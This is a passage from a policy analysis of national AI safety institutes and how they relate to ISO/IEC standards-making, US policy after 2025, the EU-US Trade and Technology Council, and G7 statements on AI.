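The central office also cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, although the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year. A member of an ISO/IEC security committee warns on the blog ISO27001security that countries can use this deadline to block a standard they dislike, by raising side issues until time runs out.

National standards bodies hold the votes. The AI subcommittee had 45 participating members when Roberts and Ziosi wrote. If all of them, and nobody else, voted on an enquiry draft, 30 would have to support it, but 12 votes against would defeat it, because 12 is more than a quarter of 45. The nine countries in the Network could not block a draft alone, even if they all had participating seats and voted together. The EU has no vote of its own, so the EU AI Office would have to rely on member states.

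A standard that wins these votes gains a status that a private agreement among institutes would lack. World Trade Organization rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards, and the principles for deciding which standards count as international include openness and consensus. The Seoul signatories would find it hard to meet those principles with standards they wrote for themselves.

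### What an institute can do without a vote

The simplest way for an institute to help make international standards is through its national standards body. ISO explains that comments from people and organisations in each country form the basis of the national vote, so an institute can submit its own. The national body can also nominate an institute's researcher to the working group that writes the draft. Better still, it can propose a new standard on the institute's behalf. A proposer nominates a project leader and should supply a first draft if it can, so the institute could provide both. The project leader would have to set aside national positions, which might be awkward for someone from CAISI, given its instructions.

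Taking part in standards work takes a great deal of time. One expert interviewed by Roberts and Ziosi estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, by which time a fast standard could already be written. Another said that large technology companies pay people to work on standards 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Some companies also place experts on several national committees at once. Institutes have better access to government than charities do, but they are unlikely to match the hours that companies put in.

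An institute might also seek a liaison, a formal link that lets an outside organisation take part without voting. The fullest kind, category A, allows an organisation to attend committee meetings, nominate experts and propose new standards. However, ISO/IEC require such an organisation to be a legal entity with members worldwide or across a broad region. A national institute has no such members. The Network does, but Adan and colleagues described it in 2024 as a gathering of entities and not an entity itself. It might qualify for category C, which covers only one working group and does not allow it to lead or propose projects. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote would have to approve the link. Two private groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already have liaisons with the AI committees, but Roberts and Ziosi thought the committees' relationships with institutes appeared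 weak.

Supplying a finished document may suit institutes best, because they already write technical guidance. A committee can adopt an outside organisation's published document as a Publicly Available Specification, which needs only an eight-week vote and a simple majority. Within six years, the committee must convert the specification into something more permanent or withdraw it. An organisation can also apply to become a "recognised submitter" and propose its documents as full international standards. The votes for this take at least 24 weeks in total, and a text leaves the fast procedure if members find that it needs immediate technical changes. The Network's July 2026 guidance on evaluation could in principle take either route.

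### Settled problems and new ones

Roberts and Ziosi argue that bodies such as ISO should work on "trailing-edge" issues, where experts have largely settled what good practice is, and mostly write general standards on how organisations manage risk. They think these bodies should leave "leading-edge" issues at the frontier of AI, such as how to test the newest models, entirely to "regulatory intermediaries", organisations that turn general rules into detailed instructions.

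Advocates of this role for the institutes contrast AI with a shipping container. A standard can give a container's dimensions and the load it must bear, and a manufacturer needs little else. A standard for advanced AI might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, but a committee that takes two years to agree on a text cannot keep the list of tests up to date. Some of a model's relevant properties may also appear only once people are using it. So the standard needs a more detailed layer beneath it that can be revised quickly.

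One alternative would be to replace the old standards bodies. That happened with the internet, where ISO lost out to the newer Internet Engineering Task Force. But companies had to agree on internet standards or their products would not connect, whereas an AI model works without a safety standard. Companies therefore need outside pressure to adopt one, and ISO's links with governments and certifiers can provide some of that pressure. Roberts and Ziosi also reject relying on ISO's faster procedures because they think these reduce scrutiny, make it easier for companies to capture the process, and are still too slow.

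Their objection about speed is weaker when an institute has already written and tested the document, since an eight-week vote is not long. The objection about scrutiny remains, because a simple majority could approve a text that most countries had no part in writing.

Roberts and Ziosi still include institutes among the organisations that should write the detailed specifications. But their argument counts against Fort's idea that institutes could become standards bodies, partly because the experts they interviewed already felt overwhelmed by overlapping documents, some of them from institutes. It also counts against sending new test methods straight to the ISO/IEC subcommittee. The Seoul group looks much like what Roberts and Ziosi recommend, provided that it writes specifications and leaves the general standards to ISO.

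That job could be influential. Suppose an ISO standard requires developers to check whether a model can carry out a cyber-attack. The specification would set the tasks, the model's tools and the number of attempts. A model that fails on its first attempt might succeed on its tenth, so those details could determine the result. Countries such as India and Brazil could vote on the general standard but would have no say over the specification, because they are outside the Network. Fort's question about who should take part would therefore apply to the specifications too. ISO could partly answer it by reviewing and adopting a specification once practice had settled.

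The study looked mainly at fairness in large language models, and Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their findings apply to every issue. ISO also funded the research, which concludes that ISO has a secure role. But the point about speed does not depend on the interviews, because anyone can check it against the rulebook.

### Questions of value

Many interviewees also doubted that standards bodies can deal with moral disagreements. Committee members have to argue on technical grounds, and ISO/IEC do not count a vote against a draft unless it comes with technical comments. A country that finds a fairness standard unjust must therefore present its objection as a technical one.

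One example is the American "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects one group at less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most favoured group. If an employer interviews 50 of every 100 men who apply, it should interview at least 40 of every 100 women. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that a system following this rule would be illegal in the UK. Testing cannot show which country is right.

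Other interviewees replied that a standard need not take a moral position. It can give more general technical guidance, as one ISO/IEC report does by treating bias as a kind of inaccuracy and avoiding the concept of fairness. CSIS makes a similar case for the Network, arguing that governments could agree on common measurements and then each decide how much risk to accept, as they do with cars and aircraft. Adan and colleagues would also keep the acceptable level of risk out of the Network's work, because it is a question of values.

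Fort goes further than this reply allows, since her example of a standard for the Seoul group is a safety threshold, which sets how much danger is too much. The US and the EU set thresholds that differed by a factor of ten even when they were measuring the same thing, so institutes would do better to agree on how to measure and let governments choose the thresholds.

Choosing what to measure can also involve values. One hiring system might select men and women at equal rates, while another makes equally few mistakes about each, and a government has to decide which matters more. An institute can report both results but cannot make that decision on technical grounds. The problem is smaller for dangerous capabilities, because governments broadly agree that a model should not help someone build a biological weapon, even if they disagree about how much risk to tolerate. UK AISI has avoided some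 of the harder cases since February 2025, when ministers removed bias from its remit.

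## The case for limiting institutes to measurement and leaving standards to industry

Since 2025 the US government has rejected much of what Fort proposed. It thinks an institute should test models and improve testing methods, companies should write the standards, and each country should make its own laws. Other governments have to take this view seriously even if they disagree, because most companies that build the most capable models are American.

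### The administration's argument

The administration's main worry is that early rules hold back innovation. In the June 2025 U.S. Department of Commerce statement that replaced the US institute with CAISI, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He did not name any company that the old institute had limited, and the institute had no power to limit companies. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) found the wording somewhat contradictory because Lutnick also promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards.

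The worry is still reasonable, because people who write a rule early tend to fix in place whatever they believed at the time. The US and the EU chose training compute as an indicator of a model's power before developers released "reasoning" models, for which it may be a worse guide. A government that had spent longer on measurement might have chosen a better indicator, or at least known how inaccurate compute was.

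CAISI must therefore concentrate on what the statement calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It must also assess rival countries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and track how the US is doing in international competition. Part of this job is closer to intelligence work than to the safety science that the old institute's founders had talked about.

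The administration also thinks that existing agencies know their own sectors best. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the July 2025 plan calls evaluations a critical tool for measuring how reliable AI is in regulated industries, and recommends guidelines to help federal agencies evaluate their own use of AI. A medical regulator already knows which mistakes kill patients, so it mainly needs a good way to measure how often an AI system makes them. Similarly, Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to use existing criminal laws against people who hack computers with AI, according to the White House's published text.

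The Plan assumes that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, draws this lesson from 5G mobile networks. The Chinese company Huawei became the default supplier in large parts of the world, and many countries then found its equipment too cumbersome to replace, even after security warnings, according to Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. The administration therefore wants to export American chips, models and applications as packages. If that works, other countries will adopt American technical conventions along with the products, without the United States having to win a vote at ISO.

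The US has not left the committees, however. In the Plan, it accuses international bodies of promoting "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, but it also wants to take an active part in them because China might otherwise fill the gap, as Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* explains. The G7 and the G20 are among the bodies where the US wants to counter rivals' influence under the Plan, according to the Atlantic Council.

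NIST promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (13 February 2026) that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" and for evaluation methods that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". It added that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts, including a draft guide to benchmark tests. The administration therefore agrees with Variengien and Martinet that an institute is useful in international talks. They hoped an institute would help governments understand one another's evidence, while the administration mainly wants CAISI to spread American methods and protect American companies.

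### Three claims that people run together

American officials tend to make three claims together: that AI needs no new international body, that institutes need no safety mandate, and that governments should leave standards to industry. Many people accept one of these claims and reject the others.

The administration has been most consistent in opposing a new international body. "We totally reject global governance of AI", Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as quoted in New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September US officials planned to ask the G20 not to create new institutions for governing AI, while Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*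 praised him for telling the UN Security Council in 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. Kerry and colleagues also oppose a single world regulator, although they want much more cooperation between existing forums.

More than 20 leaders, mostly European, want binding safety measures for advanced AI, but neither the US nor China has joined them, according to InfoCom's *Η αμερικανική κυβέρνηση θα αποκαλεί την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «super intelligence»* (2026). Whether institutes are useful has little to do with this dispute. UK AISI can brief a British negotiator and test a model with its Japanese counterpart without a world regulator. The US also leaves room for some cooperation of this kind. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that talks with allies about responding to certain national security threats were continuing, according to Nextgov's *US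 opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

The administration's objection to a safety mandate is narrower than it sounds. Lutnick took "safety" out of the institute's name, but cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons had been central to the work of safety institutes from the start. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, though the advocacy group favours more oversight. In October 2026 CAISI and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The British government had also narrowed its institute's work to security.

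The claim about standards has the most support from industry. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that six large American technology companies agreed in September 2026 to develop standards and best practices together, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called their agreement a starting point for industry-wide standards. However, the administration does not keep government out of standards altogether. NIST is organising the drafting of initial texts for standards committees, and the administration wants "US dominance" of international standards, which would be hard to achieve if it left them entirely to others. It mostly opposes giving a government body the final say over the text of standards, or the power to make companies follow them.

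### How measurement shapes policy

Supporters of a wider role answer that an institute cannot measure without shaping policy, because someone has to choose what to measure. The Action Plan, for example, tells NIST to test leading Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party directives and to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on managing AI risks. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the guidance never specifically mentioned misinformation. A minister who receives regular reports on Chinese propaganda and none on discrimination will probably worry more about propaganda. Both instructions may be defensible, but elected politicians chose them for political reasons that had little to do with measurement science.

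An institute's choice of test can also change which models a rule covers. Order 14409 lets the government ask for access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners, and a classified test of cyber skills helps decide which models are covered. If the test had 100 tasks and a model had to solve 50 to be covered, a model that solved 45 would not be. If the designers then replaced ten of the tasks it failed with ten it could do, the same model would score 55 and be covered, even though the rule had not changed.

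Voluntary methods can also become compulsory later, sometimes in another country. A European committee could borrow an American test for a standard that supports the AI Act, which would give companies a strong legal reason to use it. Something similar can happen within the US. The law firm briefing *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that customers can write voluntary commitments into contracts, courts may come to treat them as a sign of reasonable care, and legislators often base rules on what an industry already does. A company that breaks a public promise may also face legal action for deceptive practices.

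The administration could accept all this and still argue that, although somebody has to choose the tests, elected governments should decide what follows from the results. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that Americans' representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other countries "should do the same for your people", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. If the EU turns an American test into a legal requirement, that is the EU's decision, and European voters can hold their own politicians responsible for it. That possibility is also a reason to send CAISI to the meetings while the wording is still open.

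This is a good answer to who should decide how much risk is acceptable, and Adan and colleagues would agree with it, but it does not show that industry should write the tests. Companies know their models best, but they also gain from tests that their models pass easily. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. The paper proposes a new body to accredit and fund independent evaluators. Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS (2026) made a related objection to Order 14409. He argued that if companies that build the equivalent of cyber weapons can choose whether to involve the government, national security depends on the judgement and goodwill of a few firms.

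The argument also depends on the institute supplying measurement science, and other researchers can check or reuse its results only if they are published. CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems by August 2026, when members of Congress began to ask why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so even a company that would help write industry's standards saw a need for a stronger government tester.

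### What changed in autumn 2026

The administration had already become somewhat more cautious by the summer. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) saw a shift in Order 14409 and a national security memorandum that followed it within days. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. That autumn's measures went further on safety but kept most of the administration's original position on standards.

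On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. According to Arnold & Porter, the companies promised four kinds of checks:

- controls that monitor what models can do and stop them hacking into other systems
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work
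- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the results

The accord goes beyond the June 2025 statement because the companies accept that outsiders should check their safeguards. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it is voluntary and provides for no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will presumably choose their own auditors, and they will meet regularly to set the standards. ABC News reported that by November the administration had not said how it would monitor any of this. CAISI could have taken on the job of checking whether the auditors' tests are any good, which would have fitted a mandate limited to measurement.

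On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order also required the White House science adviser to propose a legal definition of the new term by late November. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns that American terms may begin to differ from those in international industry standards. This could cause practical trouble abroad, because committees usually have to agree on definitions before they can agree on much else.

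A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The other three leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department or NIST. Officials have since asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted by ABC News. This could give CAISI's experts more influence over what American negotiators say, or leave them mostly taking instructions.

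The dialogue with China is the more surprising change. In late September the two governments agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. His remarks are reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), which is Russian state media, but Report.az's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026) gives the same account and cites the official text of the speech.

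Testing models before release is the institutes' field, and the US now plans to discuss it with a country outside the Network. This does not contradict the American position on international bodies, because two governments can talk without creating such a body. Neither report mentions CAISI. If the talks become technical, someone who has tested models will have to take part, and that could as easily be the NSA as CAISI.

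Congress may change the position more than the White House has. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so the bill needs either substantial Republican support or Trump's signature. Trump has left himself some room to sign, because the accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

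## The record in the Trade and Technology Council

The TTC took up AI at its first meeting, in Pittsburgh in September 2021, two years before the first AI safety institutes existed. The US and the EU agreed there to cooperate on standards for new technologies, including AI, according to a Commission press release that IEU Monitoring reprinted. The work went to Working Group 1, a group of officials and experts. NIST, which later housed the US institute, supplied much of the American expertise.

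### A roadmap and a list of terms

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, dated 1 December 2022, set out the plan for this work. The two sides intended to set up three expert groups, on terminology, on standards and tools, and on monitoring risks. They sorted the groups' tasks into short-term and long-term objectives but set no dates. Only one of the four main products seems to have appeared.

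| Planned in December 2022 | Published result |
|---|---|
| Shared definitions of AI terms | 65 terms in May 2023; 13 new and 24 amended terms in April 2024 |
| A public online repository of metrics and methods | No public sign of one |
| A tracker of existing and emerging AI risks | No public sign of one |
| Compatible tests of AI risks | No public sign of any |

Both sides protected their freedom to make law. Under the roadmap, choosing metrics together would not "constrain or prejudge the regulatory activities of the two parties". The European Commission's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap* (2023), which summarises presentations by Commission and NIST officials, states more directly that the "TTC will not produce standards". The experts could at most prepare material for a standards body to use. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*,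 thought the TTC's non-binding nature would limit its effect on AI.

Consumer groups had the opposite worry. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warns that agreed definitions could pre-empt laws that parliaments were still debating. If officials defined "bias" too narrowly, for example, they might leave out kinds of discrimination that the EU deals with.

Ministers launched the expert groups in May 2023, according to AmCham Norway's *Input on the first edition of TTC WG1 EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy*, and published the first list of terms at the same meeting. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence First Edition* places European and American definitions side by side where both existed, then chooses one or combines them. For "profiling", the automated use of personal data to assess or predict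 things about someone, the European, American and final definitions all use the same text from the EU's data protection law. NIST could accept European wording easily because the list was not binding. The experts also left out every term that legislators were still defining, which partly met the consumer groups' objection but excluded the terms with the most legal weight.

The experts revised the list after a call for comments drew 34 contributions. Nobody had commented on 24 of the 65 terms. The Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* treats this as evidence of an emerging consensus, but it could equally reflect a lack of interest.

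The list is still the TTC's best example of technical staff shaping a text on AI. Three of the six experts it names worked for NIST, one worked for the Commission and two came from outside organisations. Shared vocabulary has some practical value, since two laboratories that mean different things by "accuracy" cannot compare their results. But the experts published the first edition six months before the UK and the US announced their institutes, so the institutes played no part in it.

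### What ministers promised in Leuven

The institutes first became part of the Council's work at its sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency, reported that the EU AI Office and the US institute would work together on tools to evaluate AI models, and a later Atlantic Council commentary described the agreement the same way.

The official text was more modest than the news reports. In the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the two bodies "committed to establishing a Dialogue to deepen their collaboration", mainly by exchanging scientific information on subjects such as benchmarks, potential risks and future trends. Ministers added that this would help carry out the 2022 roadmap, which has "Evaluation and Measurement Tools" in its title. That is probably why the news reports mentioned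 tools. Margrethe Vestager, who co-chaired the meeting for the Commission, told reporters that the cooperation would also cover how to interpret each side's rules.

Ministers also promised to keep coordinating their contributions to the G7, the G20 and the OECD. They gave the institutes no part in this work, which is close to the role that Variengien and Martinet proposed for institutes three months later.

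Other parts of the statement were much more definite. The two sides already had a joint early-warning system for semiconductor shortages, which they said had helped them monitor the gallium and germanium markets, and they intended to extend it for three years. They also said their cooperation had helped produce common international standards for charging heavy electric vehicles. By contrast, the institutes' Dialogue had no fixed term and no product to deliver. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024) reported that Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, nevertheless expected the collaboration to grow stronger, "all led by the TTC".

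### One meeting on the record

The Dialogue did meet. On 11 July 2024 the directors of the two bodies, Elizabeth Kelly and Lucilla Sioli, led a discussion at the Department of Commerce in Washington. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024), it focused on three topics:

- watermarking and other ways to show that AI produced a piece of content
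- government computing infrastructure
- AI for the good of society, mainly weather modelling

NIST also mentions a discussion of best practices and key risks, but testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities was not among the main topics. The participants included officials from the US weather agency and experts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The meeting sounds more like a general one on scientific cooperation than a working session between two teams of evaluators. The institutes expressed a "shared interest" in exploring watermarking tools.

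There appears to be no public record of a second session, or of any joint test, benchmark or paper. Ministers had mainly asked for an exchange of information, and staff may have continued that privately. Some of the work may also have moved to the Network, which discussed AI-generated content at its first meeting that November, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024).

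On 16 September 2024, senior officials reviewed the TTC's work and stressed the importance of continued collaboration on AI. However, the European Commission's *EU and US high-level officials meet to take stock of ongoing cooperation* (2024) mentions neither institute. On technology standards, it highlights plastics recycling and digital identity.

There seems to be no record of a TTC ministerial meeting after Leuven. Ministers had met about twice a year until then, according to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, which found few groundbreaking results but considered regular contact between officials one of the forum's main benefits. On that schedule, another meeting was due in late 2024 or early 2025, as PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, noted in March 2025. The pause may therefore have begun while President Biden was still in office. In April 2024, the Commission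 had said that both sides would use their election periods to reflect on ways forward (Eunews, 2024).

PISM expected the Trump administration to ignore the TTC rather than abolish it, and this is roughly what happened. In April 2026 Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said Washington had little interest in reviving the forum or in any "formal structure" (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026, *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*).

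### Tariffs and a dialogue about a dialogue

Trade relations since then have centred on tariffs. The two sides reached a political agreement in July 2025 and issued a joint statement on 21 August. In a written reply to the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (2025) described the result mainly as protection for European exporters, with American tariffs on cars falling from 27.5 to 15 per cent. The agreement neither restored the TTC's working groups nor settled the trade dispute. In May 2026 Trump threatened a 25 per cent tariff on European cars because the EU was slow to approve its side of the deal, according to Brussels Signal's *Brussels urges Washington to restore 15 per cent tariff cap before summer* (2026).

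The US also made lowering its 50 per cent tariffs on steel and aluminium conditional on the EU easing its digital rules, Corlin and Tadeo reported. The Commission refused to change its laws but agreed to discuss a "digital dialogue". According to InfoCom, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the two sides were considering a joint body that would give Washington a say in how the EU applies its technology and competition rules to American companies. The Commission confirmed only that it was discussing a dialogue to clear up misunderstandings and strengthen cooperation.

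AI became more urgent in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its most advanced models and the company switched them off for everyone. European officials raised the matter in Washington. At the G7 summit on 17 June, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the US and the EU should be "strong partners in AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. She looked forward to working with the US on testing AI, the subject the institutes know best, and compared it to testing aircraft before anyone flies them (Mediafax, *Ursula von der Leyen*).

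An American proposal later that month had other priorities. According to the Bulgarian site Investor.bg, which cites Bloomberg, the one-page draft offered the EU a partnership on "pro-innovation" regulation, research, and exports of AI packages to partner countries. Some European governments suspected the proposal was meant to promote American products.

At the end of June, Roberto Viola, the Commission official who helped launch the institutes' Dialogue in 2024, returned to Washington for what the Commission called a dialogue about a possible future dialogue. The Armenian site Mitk.am reports that the agenda covered AI, cybersecurity, chips, protecting children online, connectivity and digital trade. The State Department said the way forward on AI and chips was deregulation and cooperation. Neither the reported agenda nor the American draft gives a role to CAISI or the EU AI Office. There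 is no sign yet that the digital dialogue has formally begun.

According to Mitk.am, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, called in late September for more cooperation between national AI safety bodies and said the EU would keep pursuing an international safety agreement despite American opposition. She made the remarks at a conference in Brussels and did not announce anything agreed with Washington.

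### Why so little came of it

The institutes' mandate depended on the TTC's ministers, who stopped meeting. Raimondo had said that the TTC would lead the cooperation, and the Leuven statement did not provide for it to continue without the TTC. No report was due by a set date, so the Dialogue could lapse without anyone cancelling it. A mandate with a named product and a deadline would have made the failure visible, although a government that had lost interest could still have abandoned the work.

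Politics does not fully explain why the institutes produced no joint test. They had more than nine months between Leuven and Trump's return to office, and the only session they are known to have held was largely about watermarks and weather. Both bodies were new, however, so it would be unfair to conclude that they could never have produced one. They also had almost no chance to influence the ministers, who announced the Dialogue on the day of their last meeting. The TTC provides no documented case of an institute's findings changing a ministerial text, but this is weak evidence that it cannot happen.

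A rival explanation is that the two sides had little to align, because the EU was writing binding law while the US relied mostly on voluntary guidance. The German Marshall Fund (2024) argued that any plan for cooperation had to start from the differences between the AI Act and Biden's executive order. The TTC's documents support this to some extent. In the roadmap, the two sides acknowledged that they might disagree about who should be responsible for assessing risks and about the balance between regulation and voluntary measures. The experts then kept contested legal terms off their list, and European officials could hardly have negotiated a definition that the European Parliament was about to vote on.

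This probably explains why the list of terms was so cautious. It explains the institutes' lack of output less well, because two governments can use the same test and attach different legal consequences to the result. The roadmap also described technical tools as necessary "regardless of respective policy landscapes". The legal contrast was only partial, because when ministers met in Leuven, Biden's order still required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. Virkkunen has since argued that the two sides are closer than they look, partly because American courts help police technology companies, according to Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026).

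The difference in law also cannot explain why the meetings stopped, because it already existed when the two sides wrote the roadmap and both editions of the list. Instead, each government's interest in the forum changed. The US and the EU still revive old formats when they want to. For example, they resumed their dialogue on China with an eighth round in Brussels, more than two years after the previous one in September 2024, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

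Since 2025 the two explanations have become harder to separate, because European regulation is now a subject of the trade dispute. Most of the American complaints concern laws on online platforms and competition, which have little to do with testing advanced models. But CAISI has instructions to guard against foreign regulation that the US considers burdensome, and the EU AI Office enforces the AI Act. If the two bodies resumed their Dialogue, each would have reason to wonder whether the other's technical questions were also meant to help its side in the trade talks.

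## The record in the G7

TTC ministers stopped meeting in 2024, but the G7 has issued texts on AI under every presidency since Japan's in 2023. Its leaders and ministers have mentioned the institutes in a few of them, mostly to encourage coordination or discussion. When they wanted specific work done, they usually asked the OECD or finance officials.

| Text | Who has a part in the technical work | What they are to do |
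|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct, October 2023 | AI developers (no institute existed yet) | Follow the code voluntarily |
| Ministers' declaration, Verona and Trento, March 2024 | The OECD, the UN Development Programme and UNESCO | Act as "knowledge partners" for the meeting |
| Leaders' communiqué, Apulia, June 2024 | Members' institutes and offices working on AI | Coordinate more closely on risk management and standards |
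| Hiroshima reporting framework, running since February 2025 | Developers and the OECD | Developers report on how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the reports |
| Leaders' statement on AI, Kananaskis, June 2025 | Mainly governments | Speed up the use of AI in public services and small firms |
| Ministers' declaration, Montréal, December 2025 | The OECD | Explore guidance to help people understand the company reports |
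| Ministers' declaration, Paris, May 2026 | Members of the Network, the OECD and others | Discuss how to make risk assessment frameworks more comparable |
| Leaders' growth statement, Évian, June 2026 | Finance ministers, central bank governors and the G7 cyber expert group | Discuss risks, share information and identify best practices |
| Chair's statement, online meeting, October 2026 | The Network, standards bodies and the OECD | No task, but the chair lists their work as useful to draw on |

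### From Hiroshima to Montréal

Ministers agreed on the outline of the principles behind the Hiroshima code on 7 September 2023, in an online meeting scheduled for one hour. *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), an official summary from Japan's Cabinet Office, shows how much they relied on existing organisations. Their list of shared risks, which included disinformation, privacy and security, drew on an OECD report. They also planned joint projects with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, such as research on detecting disinformation made with AI. The G7 was therefore already used to working with other experts when the first institutes opened two months later, which may be the simplest reason the institutes have had such a small part since.

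Italy's presidency began in the same way. In the G7 (2024) declaration from Verona and Trento, ministers thanked the OECD, the UN Development Programme and UNESCO for their work as knowledge partners. In their June 2024 communiqué from Apulia, however, the leaders promised closer coordination between members' AI institutes and offices, to reach a shared understanding of risk management and advance international standards.

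Of all the G7's texts, this one probably comes closest to what Variengien and Martinet proposed a month later, because the leaders connected institutes with standards. But they asked the institutes to coordinate with one another rather than advise negotiators, and they did not ask for a particular product. It is also unclear whether the promise changed anything, because the institutes' governments had already agreed in Seoul that May to work together, and the Network grew out of that agreement.

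A year later the subject had almost disappeared. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) of RAND Europe criticised leaders for mostly leaving the safety of the most advanced models out of their discussions at Kananaskis, Canada. The leaders' main AI initiatives were a "GovAI Grand Challenge" to get governments using AI faster and a plan to help small companies adopt it. The British and Canadian institutes agreed on a partnership at the time, but the deal was bilateral. Shamir and Khullar thought G7 members could have coordinated their response to AI threats through the institutes' network. They also suggested joint research on evaluating models, and a common process for companies to disclose risks, building on the Hiroshima code.

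Leaders were still interested in technology at Kananaskis. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) finds that digital matters made up 47 per cent of all the commitments in the summit's declarations. Members appear to have kept most of these commitments. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026) puts average compliance with those on AI, quantum and digital technology at 91 per cent, and American compliance at 84 per cent. Bitter and Kirton both belong to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, which tracks the summits. High compliance is easier to achieve on a promise to help small firms use AI than on one to test dangerous models. Still, if governments tend to do what they commit to in writing, it matters that they wrote so little about testing.

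The ministers who met in Montréal on 9 December 2025 kept to the same priorities. In their declaration (G7, 2025), they endorsed sector-specific and risk-based ways to increase trust in AI and pointed to a new toolkit for small businesses. They did not mention the Network or any institute, although the Network met in San Diego that month. They made one request about the Hiroshima reports, encouraging the OECD to explore guidance that would make the reports easier to understand.

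### What an institute could do with company reports

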